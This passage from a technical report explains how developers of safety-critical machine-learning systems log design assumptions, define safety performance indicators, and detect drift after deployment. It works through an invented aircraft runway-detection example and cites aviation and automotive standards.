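The study is too small to show how common these problems are. The researchers relied on company contacts to suggest interviewees, and none of the companies made aircraft systems. The interviews also predate ISO/PAS 8800 and EASA's March 2024 guidance. But that guidance leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to the developer, so it would not have answered the interviewees' questions about metrics.

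### Bringing out unstated assumptions

Many engineers draw their safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, with claims in rectangles, evidence in circles and assumptions in ovals marked "A". The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *GSN Community Standard* (2021) defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches it. Diagrams are easier to read because the author doesn't have to repeat the assumption, but an engineer who works on a lower branch may never look at the oval near the top.

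Drawing the diagram is useful because developers have to explain why several small claims together support a large one. In the runway example, they might support "crews rarely follow wrong guidance" with "the position is rarely wrong" and "crews notice wrong positions". This reasoning holds only if crews notice the kinds of error the component makes, which is another assumption. Aviation practice requires evidence for it even though the notation does not, so each oval should refer to an entry in the assumption list that gives the reason for believing the assumption.

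AMLAS provides ready-made argument diagrams, and the one for deployment refers to a "deployment assumptions log". The log covers the hardware, the sensors, the software libraries and the model's likely inputs. Developers must support the claim that they will manage any violation of these assumptions acceptably throughout the system's life, so they can't finish the safety case without a log and a plan for when assumptions fail. Paterson and colleagues also suggest using the log as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete. This use of the log is weaker, because an assumption missing from the log will also be missing from the monitoring.

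The American research institute RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. The method includes a search for assumptions that planners do not know they have made. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) look for statements in a plan that reflect a choice, then ask what would have to be true for the choice to be right. For example, the invented runway system has one camera instead of two, which is sensible if the lens stays clean and the mount stays straight. Dewar and colleagues call an assumption important if the organisation would have to change its plans significantly were it false.

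When they applied the method to an Army doctrine, they and the doctrine's writers agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. They published a sample of nine and judged in retrospect that only the implicit assumptions in that sample were arguably important. This is a single case and the judgement was their own, but it suggests that a list copied from the assumptions stated in project documents may miss important ones.

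In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book on the method, Dewar calls an assumption "load-bearing" if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and "vulnerable" if future events could overturn it. Assumptions that are both deserve the most attention. For these, planners define signposts, which are events or thresholds that warn that an assumption is failing. They also plan shaping actions to keep the assumption true and hedging actions to prepare in case it fails.

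The haze assumption is load-bearing and vulnerable. A good signpost would be the airline's announcement of its winter timetable, which comes months before the first hazy approach and so earlier than any metric computed from flights. As a shaping action, the airline could agree to consult the developer before it opens a route. As a hedging action, it could train crews in advance to fly hazy approaches without the display.

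Most of the evidence that the method works comes from its developers. Dewar reports that a typical application finds at least one or two load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions that the planners had not stated. Dewar and colleagues admitted in 1993 that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method effective.

### What an entry contains

No standard covered so far prescribes a complete format for an entry. The table below shows an early version of the entry for haze. Four of its fields (metric, target value, threshold and evaluation period) come from EASA's Objective SA-03, and a developer would need the others to use those four.

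| Field | Invented entry for haze |
|---|---|
| Statement | At most 5 percent of the fleet's approaches take place in visibility between 3 and 8 kilometres |
| Reason | Ten years of weather records for the airports on current routes |
| Source | Distribution of visibility in the ODD |
| Dependent claims | The predicted error rate of the component |
| Consequence if false | At 20 percent haze, expected errors rise from 3.9 to 9.6 a year |
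| Owner | A named safety engineer at the developer |
| Metric | Share of approaches in haze |
| Target value | Still open |
| Threshold | Still open |
| Evaluation period | Still open |
| Data source | Airport weather reports matched with landing times |
| Response | Stop using the display in haze while engineers recalculate the error rate |
| Version | 1, with date, author and reason for the change |

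The statement has to be specific enough to be proved false. "Haze is rare on our routes" is too vague, because "rare" could describe almost any winter. The field for dependent claims lists the parts of the safety case to reopen if the assumption fails. Without it, engineers would have to reread the whole argument. The owner needs access to the data as well as responsibility for them. In this example, the engineer works for the developer but the airline knows the routes, so the two companies need an agreement before the system enters service.

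Developers should revise an entry when the product changes, for example through a new model, camera or software library. Paterson and colleagues apply their deployment checks to every later update for this reason. Developers should also revise an entry when the product's use changes, such as with a new route or crew procedure, when the hazard analysis is revised, when nobody can explain an error, or when a metric crosses its threshold.

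Each entry also needs a review date, so that developers check it even when nothing has gone wrong. Dewar warns that organisations whose plans succeed tend to forget the assumptions behind them, which become part of standard procedure until nobody thinks to question them. Developers should keep old versions of the list, because accident investigators will want to know what the developers assumed on the day of the flight.

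### The six assumptions of the runway system

The invented safety case has six main assumptions. A position counts as "wrong" only if it has a large error and the system gives no warning.

| | Assumption (invented) | Main source | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Haze occurs in at most 5 percent of approaches | ODD definition | The fleet meets the component's worst conditions more often |
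| A2 | The runway position is wrong in at most 1 of 1,000 approaches inside the ODD | Model testing | More wrong positions reach the display |
| A3 | The crew or a separate check catches 99 of 100 wrong positions | Expected behaviour of users | More crews follow wrong guidance |
| A4 | Errors do not cluster at particular airports | Choice of data | Some airports are far more dangerous than the average |
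| A5 | Camera calibration stays within tolerance between inspections | Interface with the camera | One aircraft repeats the same error on every approach |
| A6 | The system detects conditions outside the ODD and switches off | ODD definition | Crews see guidance in conditions that nobody tested |

The developers combine A2 and A3 to get the number they compare with the safety objective. If 1 approach in 1,000 has a wrong position and 1 in 100 of those goes uncaught, a crew follows wrong guidance in 1 of 100,000 approaches. For a fleet that flies 20,000 approaches a year, that is one every five years on average.

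A2 allows 20 wrong positions a year, although the developers expect only 3.9 from the test results with 5 percent haze. They left this margin for differences between the tests and real service that they could not foresee. If haze rises to 20 percent, the expected number rises to 9.6. A2 still holds, but haze, a known cause, has taken up more than a third of that margin, which is why A1 needs its own entry.

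The number of uncaught errors is most sensitive to A3, the assumption that crews catch 99 of 100 wrong positions. If they catch 98 instead, the number doubles. Haze would have to rise from 5 percent to about 15 percent to have the same effect. A3 also has the weakest evidence.

A4 is necessary because A2 limits only the average error rate across the fleet. Suppose an airport with 500 approaches a year has a taxiway that looks like a runway, and the component makes 10 errors there in a year. The error rate at that airport is 1 in 50, yet the fleet can still be within the 20 errors that A2 allows. A4 and A6 need more precise wording before anyone can measure them. Neither has a numerical limit yet, and a single missed fog bank would make A6 false if it were read literally.

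### The assumption nobody wrote down

A sceptic could say that all this effort is misdirected, because somebody is already watching the assumptions on the list and the danger comes from those that nobody wrote down.

Paterson and colleagues describe a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, for which developers had used AMLAS. During deployment, people found hazardous conditions that nobody had identified at the design stage. In one, the system classified the tissue correctly but marked too little of it on the map. The original analysis apparently did not cover the possibility that a correct classification could still mislead a doctor.

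SCSC's example of an assumption is "All credible hazards have been identified", which no developer can show to be true. The closest check is to count the hazards found after approval, since each credible one shows the assumption was false.

Dewar and colleagues concede that planners cannot know when they have found every assumption, but they expect repeated rounds to find more. Dewar's book suggests showing the list to newcomers and saying that these are all the load-bearing assumptions "we could think of", which encourages them to add what seems obvious. Review by outsiders improves the list but does not make it complete, and adding everything that anyone suggests can make it too long. Dewar and colleagues consider 2,000 important assumptions clearly too many.

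Some entries on the list also protect against causes that are not on it. A2 covers wrong positions from any cause, so glare from an unforeseen solar farm would raise the count, though slowly, and engineers would still have to find the cause. A3 also helps with any cause that doesn't also affect the crew.

Haze can affect both. Suppose crews catch 99 of 100 wrong positions in clear air but only 90 of 100 in haze, because they see the real runway later. With 5 percent haze, the fleet has 1.9 wrong positions a year in clear air and 2.0 in haze, so about 0.22 a year go uncaught. That is more than the 0.2 that the safety case allows, even though A1 and A2 are true. A3 is false, since crews catch only about 94 of 100 overall, but developers who tested it in a simulator with clear skies would not know. The list is missing the assumption that crews catch errors as well in haze as in clear air. The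 developers could have found it by taking the assumptions two at a time and asking what single event would weaken both.

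## Turning each assumption into a metric

Developers must decide what to count before anyone can compare an assumption such as "crews catch 99 of 100 wrong positions" with flight records. Most metrics for assumptions are rates, so developers need an event to count and an exposure to divide by, which is the number of times the event could have happened. They also have to decide which conditions to include and where the data will come from.

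The exposure is easy to get wrong. In the invented runway system, the right exposure for the assumption that crews catch wrong positions is the number of wrong positions, which occur on about 4 of 20,000 approaches a year. If the developers divided uncaught errors by all approaches instead, crews who never caught one would still have a success rate of 99.98 percent.

*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Reed and colleagues, 2022), a report for the British Department for Transport, describes how analysts turn single events into a rate. A car records a collision, or something that looks like one. Analysts collect these records over time, remove the false alarms, group the rest by conditions that affect safety, and divide the counts by the distance driven. The result might be the number of collisions of one type per million miles.

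### Metrics for the runway system

The table applies the same approach to the six assumptions of the invented safety case.

| | Event to count | Exposure | Conditions | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, haze is rare | Approach in visibility of 3 to 8 kilometres | All approaches by the fleet | Include approaches with the display off | Airport weather reports matched with landing times |
| A2, positions are rarely wrong | Approach with a wrong position and no warning | Approaches inside the ODD with the display on | Separate clear air from haze | Camera images and recorded flight paths |
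| A3, someone catches the errors | Wrong position that the crew or a separate check catches | All wrong positions | Separate clear air from haze | Flight paths, crew reports and simulator sessions |
| A4, errors do not cluster | Same as A2 | Approaches at one airport | Separate each airport and landing direction | Same as A2 |
| A5, cameras stay aligned | Inspection that finds a camera outside tolerance | All inspections | Separate each aircraft | Maintenance records, and each aircraft's average sideways error |
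| A6, the system switches off outside the ODD | Approach on which the display stays on outside the ODD | Approaches that leave the ODD | Separate fog, darkness and unmarked runways | Weather reports, landing times and runway records |

A4 and A6 needed more precise wording before they could be measured. A4 now means that no airport's error rate is more than a stated multiple of the fleet's average. A6 means that the display goes blank within ten seconds on a stated share of the approaches that leave the ODD. The developers will fill in both numbers when they set thresholds.

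The data for A6 must come from a source independent of the system's own detector, such as airport weather reports, although these are cruder. The detector would count only the approaches it recognised as outside the ODD, so the metric would look nearly perfect however many it missed.

Wrong positions are too rare to measure A3 quickly in service. At about four a year, the fleet would need 25 years to produce 100 of them. The developers therefore need to use simulator sessions or measure a related event that happens more often. UC Davis' *Safety Metrics*, a page about research on automated trucks, suggests takeover success rates and the frequency of unacknowledged alerts. The airline could count how often crews respond to the display's warnings. This would be indirect evidence, because A3 concerns errors that come without a warning.

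The model's average accuracy would test none of the six assumptions well, although developers already have the figure from testing. When haze rises from 5 to 20 percent of approaches, accuracy falls only from 99.98 to 99.95 percent, and engineers can't identify the cause from that drop. Accuracy doesn't cover the crew, which A3 is about, and developers usually measure it inside the ODD, so it doesn't cover A6 either. A fleet average also combines one bad airport or one misaligned camera with all the good ones, which makes the problem hard to see.

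A2 is the closest match, but even there the result depends on whether errors are counted per image or per approach. If the camera takes 600 images per approach, one approach with 600 wrong images lowers the accuracy per image as much as 600 approaches with one wrong image each. The crew on that one approach would see wrong guidance all the way down, while each of the 600 crews would see only a brief flicker.

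### What makes a metric a safety performance indicator

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, defines safety performance indicators (SPIs) as "performance metrics that are specifically related to safety". Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, found this too general, because people were applying the term to metrics that had little to do with safety. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, Koopman and Kane (2021) proposed defining an SPI as a measurement-based metric that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case".

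Under this definition, a camera's rate of missed objects becomes an SPI only once the developer adds a threshold and names the claim that is false if the rate crosses it. If the rate does cross it, the developer has found an error in the safety case and has to correct it. The rate alone is not enough because 1 percent might be fine in a car whose other sensors see the same objects and unacceptable in a car without them. The narrower definition suits design assumptions better because the developer has to say which part of the argument each metric tests.

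*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) quotes the narrower wording as UL 4600's own and cites a 2023 version of the standard, so the two definitions may have merged. It also points out that a claim can be false while its SPI shows no problem. In the invented example, an airport could report 9 kilometres of visibility while haze lies over the approach path, and the haze metric would stay low although the assumption was false.

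A key performance indicator (KPI) measures how well a product performs. Koopman and Kane's example is how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have no connection with crashes. The share of approaches on which the runway display is available would be a KPI, because no claim in the safety case depends on that share.

An SPI also differs from a safety monitor, which intervenes while the system is operating, for instance by blanking the display when the runway position jumps. A monitor acts on one aircraft within seconds, while an SPI may need data from the whole fleet. Koopman and Kane imagine a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. When a car has such an incident, nobody can tell from that car alone whether the incident was the one the safety case allowed or part of a trend.

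The term "safety performance indicator" (SPI) is older and looser in aviation. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines an SPI as "a data-based parameter used for monitoring and assessing safety performance", where the performance is that of a country or a service provider. An airline could use its number of runway excursions (landings or take-offs in which an aircraft leaves the runway) per 100,000 flights without connecting it to any safety case. Koopman and Kane call their definition a superset of the aviation one because it also covers technical metrics and metrics from development, but it is narrower in that it requires a claim in a safety case. A developer and an airline that both promise to "monitor SPIs" could therefore mean different things.

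### Leading and lagging metrics

All six metrics in the table are leading metrics, which count events or conditions that tend to come before harm. Lagging metrics count harm that has already happened, such as runway excursions.

The invented airline could learn little from lagging metrics alone. Its safety case allows a crew to follow wrong guidance once every five years on average. At that rate, about 82 percent of years would have no cases. If the rate doubled, 67 percent of years would still have none. According to Ratiu and colleagues, relying only on lagging indicators is explicitly unacceptable under UL 4600.

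Leading metrics produce far more data, but they predict harm only if the events they count are connected with it. Perren and colleagues caution that nobody has yet established how leading SPIs for automated vehicles correlate with risk, and that nobody can until the vehicles are in use. UL 4600 addresses this by comparing what the leading metrics predict with what the lagging metrics later show, and recalibrating. For the runway system, this comparison could take decades if it used only cases of crews following wrong guidance. The developers could check the leading metrics sooner against a more common outcome, such as landings far from the centreline.

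### An argument for trusting the indicators

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), but the reasons they should keep a product safe are often left implicit. Ratiu and colleagues set out this reasoning in an argument diagram. Its top claim is that the SPIs, as part of the company's safety management, keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. This is true only if the developers have defined enough SPIs, collect and analyse violations in time, and respond to them adequately.

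A sufficient set of SPIs includes lagging ones, which record every accident and near miss, and leading ones, which give a warning early enough for people to act. Together they must cover the important parts of the safety case. A large safety case has too many claims for each to have its own SPI, so the developers must choose which claims to track. They must also revise the SPIs when the product or its surroundings change, and record which version of the product each measurement came from.

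When engineers learn of a violation, they look for its root cause and check for trends across several SPIs. They have less time with a larger fleet, because it accumulates risk faster. They may then restrict operations, from lowering speeds to grounding every vehicle. They may also shorten maintenance intervals, retrain the model or correct the safety case.

Ratiu and colleagues then list eleven ways in which their own argument could fail. For example, the world may be too varied for any set of SPIs to be sufficient, or a response may come too late. They propose eight "meta-SPIs" to detect such failures by measuring whether the SPIs are working. One records losses that occur without warning from any lower-level SPI. Others record when an SPI is violated again before engineers have finished analysing the last violation, when nobody can find the cause of a violation, and when a response does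 not stop further violations.

A meta-SPI that is triggered only by a loss gives a late warning. Another meta-SPI compares levels of the argument, which makes it more useful for finding missing assumptions. If the share of errors that crews catch fell while every metric beneath it looked normal, the developers would know that their list of assumptions had missed a cause, perhaps that crews catch fewer errors in haze. The proposal, which Ratiu and colleagues describe as initial work, is still untested and is most useful at present as a checklist.

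### Connecting indicators to a risk model

A violated SPI shows that a claim is false, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. To address this, Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, extend AdvoCATE, a tool for building safety cases that they work on at NASA's Ames Research Center. The tool models an accident as a sequence in which causes lead to a hazard and the hazard leads to harm, with barriers along the way that may stop it. Each cause has a probability, and each barrier has an "integrity", the probability that it works. An indicator consists of a metric, a threshold and an exposure, and developers attach it to a cause, a barrier or a claim in the argument.

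The example is an aircraft that taxis itself along the centreline of a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility and at 25 knots. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers. The harm to avoid is the aircraft running off the side of the runway. Obscured centreline markings are one cause, and one barrier is a failover that disengages the network when it can no longer be trusted.

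Denney and Pai first calculate a baseline. The failover worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its integrity is 75 percent. They assume that the markings are obscured in 5 percent of taxi operations. With these and the other values, the model gives a probability of 1.6 in 100,000 that the aircraft leaves the runway.

Suppose the operator then lets the network stay engaged for longer, so that aircraft clear the runway faster. Over the next ten operations the failover fails four times, although its indicator allows only two failures. Denney and Pai combine the new data with the test results by Bayes' rule, which here amounts to adding up the counts:

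updated integrity = (*s* + *y*) / (*t* + *n*) = (24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71 percent

Here *s* is the number of successes in *t* tests, and *y* is the number of successes in *n* operations in service. The same method raises the estimate for obscured markings from 5 to 6.7 percent. With both changes, the model gives a probability of 2.4 in 100,000, or 1.49 times the baseline. The official risk category is still "low", so a manager who looked only at the category would miss the increase.

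In the last step, the operator also tolerates larger deviations from the centreline, and emergency braking starts later. The probability rises to about 24 in 100,000, 15 times the baseline, and this may happen before any aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call this practical drift, a gradual loss of safety margin through convenient changes that look harmless because nothing has gone wrong yet. Engineers can plot the risk ratio over time to see how fast the margin is shrinking.

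The numbers are illustrative, and the baseline is well above the one-in-a-million target that the paper uses elsewhere. The calculation is also inconsistent about exposure, because it counts all six operations without a failure as successes of the failover but assumes the markings were obscured only in the four operations with a failure. If the failover was needed only in those four, it failed every time, and its updated integrity is 24/36, or 67 percent.

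Combining test and service counts can also hide a breach. Suppose the invented runway component made 2 errors in 10,000 test approaches and then 8 in its first 5,000 approaches in service. The combined rate is about 0.7 per 1,000, within the 1 per 1,000 that A2 allows, but the rate in service is 1.6 per 1,000. Developers should therefore check the service data separately before combining them with test results.

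Denney and Pai also propose a condition for consistency between the indicators and the safety case. They define two operations: *F* extracts the indicators from an argument, and *G* builds a skeleton argument around a set of indicators. Applying *G* and then *F* to a set of indicators must return exactly the same set. Applying *F* and then *G* to an argument must produce a skeleton whose reasoning is all in the original argument, which may contain more. In practice, the argument must give a reason for every indicator, and developers need an indicator for every measurable quantity in the argument.

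The runway safety case would fail this test if it included the claim that crews catch 99 of 100 errors but had no metric for A3. The test cannot detect an assumption missing from both the argument and the indicators.

### Choosing the claims to measure

*From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for deciding which claims in a safety case need a safety performance indicator (SPI). Experts rate how far they accept each of the lowest-level claims and how much information they have about it. Formulas convert these ratings into values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and carry the values up to the top claim. Where a claim's uncertainty is too high, developers raise specific doubts about it and try to answer them. They define an SPI if only data from service can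 settle a doubt.

Laxman and colleagues tried this on a function that steers cars through construction zones. Experts were undecided about the claim that the car first detects objects early enough, rating it 0.5 for acceptance and 0.6 for information. These ratings gave a belief of 0.3, a disbelief of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.4, above the limit of 0.2. The SPI for this claim is the rate of detections that leave less than a minimum time before a collision. The study produced four SPIs, all leading indicators, but their thresholds are placeholders and there are no field data yet.

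The method can miss design assumptions that later become false. Its formula defines uncertainty as 1 minus the information rating, so a claim that experts consider well documented never reaches the examination stage. The runway developers have ten years of weather records for A1 and would probably rate their information highly. A1 would then get no SPI, although a new winter timetable could make it false. The filter would be better if experts also considered whether a claim could become false after approval.

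A later trial did run SPIs, although only in simulation. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, used a network that detects traffic cones. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66 percent. During simulated drives, a frame of video counted as a violation if the network missed at least half the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the software calculated:

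belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

where *r* is the number of frames without a violation and *s* the number with one. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83, and three violations among the ten reduce it to 0.58. The software then updated its confidence in the claim about the network's performance. Good frames raised confidence gradually, while violations caused an additional, immediate penalty. In one drive, confidence fell when the network missed several cones, probably because they hid one another, and it recovered slowly.

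This rule reacts faster than Denney and Pai's method of adding up counts, but unlike theirs, it doesn't produce a probability that engineers could put into a risk model. Herd and colleagues consider the two approaches complementary. They also acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning and that their method assumes successive groups of frames are independent. That assumption is doubtful on a road, where the car sees the same cones for several seconds. The simulator also supplied the correct position of every cone, information a real car would not have.

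### How metrics mislead

An average can hide a group for which the system works badly. Perren and colleagues report a recommendation by the British Law Commissions that automated vehicles should not be more dangerous for one group, such as pedestrians, even if they are safer overall. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, likewise warn that risk can shift from one group to another while the total falls. The remedy is to calculate the metric separately for each group, as the runway developers do for A4, where each airport is a group.

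But small groups produce false alarms. Suppose the fleet serves 40 airports with 500 approaches each and averages the 20 errors a year that A2 allows, with the same risk at every airport. Each airport would average half an error a year, but in about 44 percent of years at least one airport would have three or more by chance. Ten errors at one airport would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The developers should choose the groups in advance and allow for the number of comparisons.

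A proxy can also mislead, because it is useful only as long as its relation to the real quantity stays the same. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) discusses a car that must detect pedestrians at a crossing. The car cannot directly measure how often it misses a pedestrian, so engineers may use a proxy such as the network's estimate of its own uncertainty, or the weather and the time of day.

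Suppose the runway developers estimate the number of wrong positions from how often crews press a button to reject the guidance. New users press it nearly every time the guidance is wrong, but after a year many just look out of the window instead. The count falls and A2 seems to improve. The developers therefore need to recheck the proxy regularly and whenever the model, the camera or the crew procedures change. They could show crews deliberately wrong guidance in a simulator and count how many still press the button, because a random sample of a few hundred approaches would probably contain no wrong positions. The definition of the event must also stay fixed. Denney and Pai keep counting failures by the original requirement even after an operator has relaxed it, because relaxing it would otherwise make the metric look better.

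A metric can also improve because people use the system less. At 20 percent haze, the runway component makes an expected 9.6 errors a year. If crews start switching the display off in haze, that number falls to 1.6, and the rate per approach with the display on falls from 4.8 to 1.0 per 10,000. Passengers are safer from display errors, but the component is no better, and the errors will return if crews switch the display back on. The developers should therefore report clear air and haze separately, with the number of uses beside each rate. If crews never use the display in haze, the haze entry should read "no data" instead of zero errors. A1 still shows the real share of approaches in haze because it includes those with the display off.

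The cone-detection trial by Herd and colleagues has a similar flaw. Their software counts a frame without cones as a success, so driving along a road with no cones increases confidence that the network can detect them. Counting only the frames that contain cones would correct this.

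## Recording data and measuring without the right answer

Some metrics for the invented runway system need only a record of conditions, such as the visibility on each approach. Others need the true position of the runway in the camera image, which nobody on board knows at the time. Developers therefore have to record enough data for someone to work out that position later, and until then rely on measurements that don't require it.

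### What to record

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, describes a basic monitor as one that captures an ML component's inputs and predictions and calculates metrics from them. Checking design assumptions requires more data than this, because the assumptions also concern the weather, the camera and the crew.

| What to record | Invented example | Main use |
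|---|---|---|
| Inputs, or a summary of them | Brightness, contrast and sharpness of each image | Detecting distribution shift |
| Outputs | Position of the four corners, including positions the system did not display | A2 and A4 |
| Confidence | The network's estimate of its own error at each corner | Estimating errors without ground truth |
| ODD conditions | Visibility, time, runway, and position of the aircraft | A1 and A6 |
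| Versions | Model, camera and calibration | A5, and separating the effects of updates |
| User actions | Switching the display off, or rejecting its guidance | A3 |
| Exposure | Every approach, including uneventful ones | The number to divide by |

The recorded outputs should include positions that the system suppressed. If the system blanks the display and discards the position, nobody can check later whether the position was right and the blanking unnecessary.

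Storage space limits how much of this developers can keep. If the invented camera takes 600 one-megabyte images per approach, the fleet produces 12 terabytes a year. Keeping only a 100-byte summary of each image reduces this to 1.2 gigabytes, but engineers can use the summaries only to answer questions they thought of in advance. If glare from a new solar farm confuses the network and no stored property reflects glare, the summaries will not explain the extra errors. A reasonable compromise is to keep summaries of every approach, but full images only from approaches with an alarm or a crew rejection and from a random 5 percent of the rest.

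EASA's recording objective also includes safeguards for data integrity. The simplest is to compare the number of recorded approaches with the number in the airline's flight log. Gaps matter most when they are not random. If the recorder loses its data whenever a crew restarts a faulty display, the missing approaches will be the ones with faults. Clocks also need to agree, because an aircraft on approach covers about 70 metres a second. If the camera's clock is one second off, an analyst will compare the image with a position 70 metres away and may record an error that never occurred.

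### Saving only alarms and incidents

If the airline kept data only from approaches on which crews rejected the guidance, crews would have caught every wrong position in the archive. A3 would then appear to hold perfectly, however many errors crews had missed.

The random 5 percent corrects this if the recorder selects those approaches before they begin. Each sampled approach then counts as 20 in the calculations. This works well for common conditions but badly for rare errors. In about 1,000 sampled approaches, the developers would expect only 0.2 wrong positions, and in about 82 percent of years they would find none. If they did find one, it would count as 20, the most A2 allows in a year. To measure A2, they need an automatic check of every approach.

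Bias can also arise because the component changes what people do. *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines a hypothetical algorithm that predicts nausea after surgery, with and without medication. Doctors may consult it only for difficult patients. They choose treatments partly from its predictions, so each treatment goes mainly to patients who are likely to do well on it. Its reassuring predictions then come true more often than they would if doctors ignored them, which delays the detection of a decline in its performance. Staff may also be more likely to document nausea when the algorithm has predicted it.

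In the invented cockpit, crews steer partly by the display. If a crew follows wrong guidance, the flight path will match it, so a match does not show that the guidance was right. Feng and colleagues suggest that hospitals could assign the medication at random, since nausea is not life-threatening. The airline could similarly leave the display off on randomly chosen approaches to see how crews fly without it.

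### Obtaining ground truth later

A more accurate sensor is usually the fastest source of ground truth. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes an aircraft that taxis by camera and must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. A network estimates the distance from the images, and GPS positions give the actual distance. The safety metric is the actual distance minus 5 metres, so a positive value is a violation.

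The runway developers could use the aircraft's satellite-derived position and the surveyed runway corners to calculate where the corners should appear in each image. The result might be available within a day of the flight, but the calculation assumes the camera is aligned correctly. A tilted mount would look like an error in the model, so analysts need to check whether the errors come from one aircraft.

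Expert review takes longer, perhaps several weeks. Reviewers should mark the corners before they see the network's answer, because the answer could influence them. They can judge a random sample of ordinary images well, but in thick haze they may not see the far corners either.

Waiting for the eventual outcome can take the longest. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) monitors a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, so its errors can take up to two weeks to appear. Outcomes are a poor way to check the runway display because crews correct most errors before landing.

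How much a delay matters depends on how much harm accumulates in the meantime. If the share of approaches with haze rises from 5 to 20 percent, the fleet has an extra 5.7 wrong positions a year. A day's delay therefore adds almost none, but a three-month wait for expert review would add about 1.4 before anyone could respond.

### Checking the boundaries of the ODD

The simplest method that needs no ground truth is to compare each recorded condition with its limits:

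accept the input if *lower limit*<sub>j</sub> ≤ *x*<sub>j</sub> ≤ *upper limit*<sub>j</sub> for every condition *j*

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built such a check for a real runway detector. It covers six quantities, including the distance to the runway, the angle of descent and the aircraft's roll. Only 64 percent of the 12,212 images in a public training set were within the limits. Their operational design domain (ODD) also required clear daylight, but the dataset had no information on weather, so the monitor could not check this requirement.

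Developers can also set limits on the images themselves. In *Monitoring of AI Models*, Kaakai and Raffi (2023) describe a monitor for a network that inspects welds at a Renault plant. They altered the brightness and blur of images until the network's performance dropped sharply, and used those points as limits. They report that in an independent laboratory's test on 11,000 images, the monitor caught 90 to 100 percent of the moderately or badly degraded ones but also raised many false alarms.

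A boundary check relies on the developers having listed every condition that matters and having a reliable sensor for each one. It fails when errors increase inside the limits, as they do with haze in the runway example.

### Comparing service data with test data

Changes in the mix of conditions may be visible only in a batch of data. A two-sample test compares a batch from service with a reference batch, usually from testing. For one quantity, such as contrast, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

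*D* = max<sub>x</sub> |*F*<sub>service</sub>(*x*) − *F*<sub>test</sub>(*x*)|

where *F*(*x*) is the share of values that are at most *x*. The population stability index (PSI) instead divides the values into bins and adds up the changes:

PSI = Σ (*q*<sub>i</sub> − *p*<sub>i</sub>) ln(*q*<sub>i</sub> / *p*<sub>i</sub>)

where *p*<sub>i</sub> and *q*<sub>i</sub> are the shares of test and service data in bin *i*. With two bins, haze and clear air, a rise in haze from 5 to 20 percent gives a PSI of 0.23. A common rule of thumb treats 0.25 as a major shift, so a change that more than doubles the number of errors would fall just short of it.

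For many quantities at once, analysts can use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares the average similarity of items within each batch to the average similarity between batches:

MMD² = mean *k*(*x*, *x*′) + mean *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × mean *k*(*x*, *y*)

where *k* measures the similarity of two items, *x* and *x*′ come from one batch, and *y* and *y*′ from the other. They can also train a classifier to tell the batches apart. If it does better than chance on examples it has not seen, the batches differ.

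These methods assume that the reference batch is suitable and the measured quantities are relevant. Their sensitivity varies widely. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected 30 percent of the smallest shifts, after an average of 7.4 days, and 90 percent of the largest, after 2 days. MMD detected no shifts of any size. PSI detected 40 percent of the smallest shifts but produced an average of 1.6 false positives, compared with 0.2 for Kolmogorov–Smirnov.

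How reliably a shift can be detected also depends on the kind of data. Nguyen and colleagues tested several detection methods on shifts that they knew had made a model worse, and allowed a 10 percent false-alarm rate. A classifier detected the shift in 98 percent of trials with records of 50 heart patients, but in only 4 percent with 50 photographs from a newer version of a standard image test. Random alarms at the permitted rate would have caught 10 percent.

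Even a perfect shift detector would not show whether a shift is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues trained their mortality model on hospital data from before 2018 and tested it on later half-years. The data had changed, but the model performed about as well as before, so a shift alarm would have been unnecessary. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older ones, its performance clearly fell and every method detected the change.

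Errors can also rise with no visible shift in the inputs. Researchers call a change in *P*(*X*), the distribution of the inputs, data drift, and a change in *P*(*Y*|*X*), the distribution of correct answers for a given input, concept drift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that monitoring the inputs gives no signal if only *P*(*Y*|*X*) changes.

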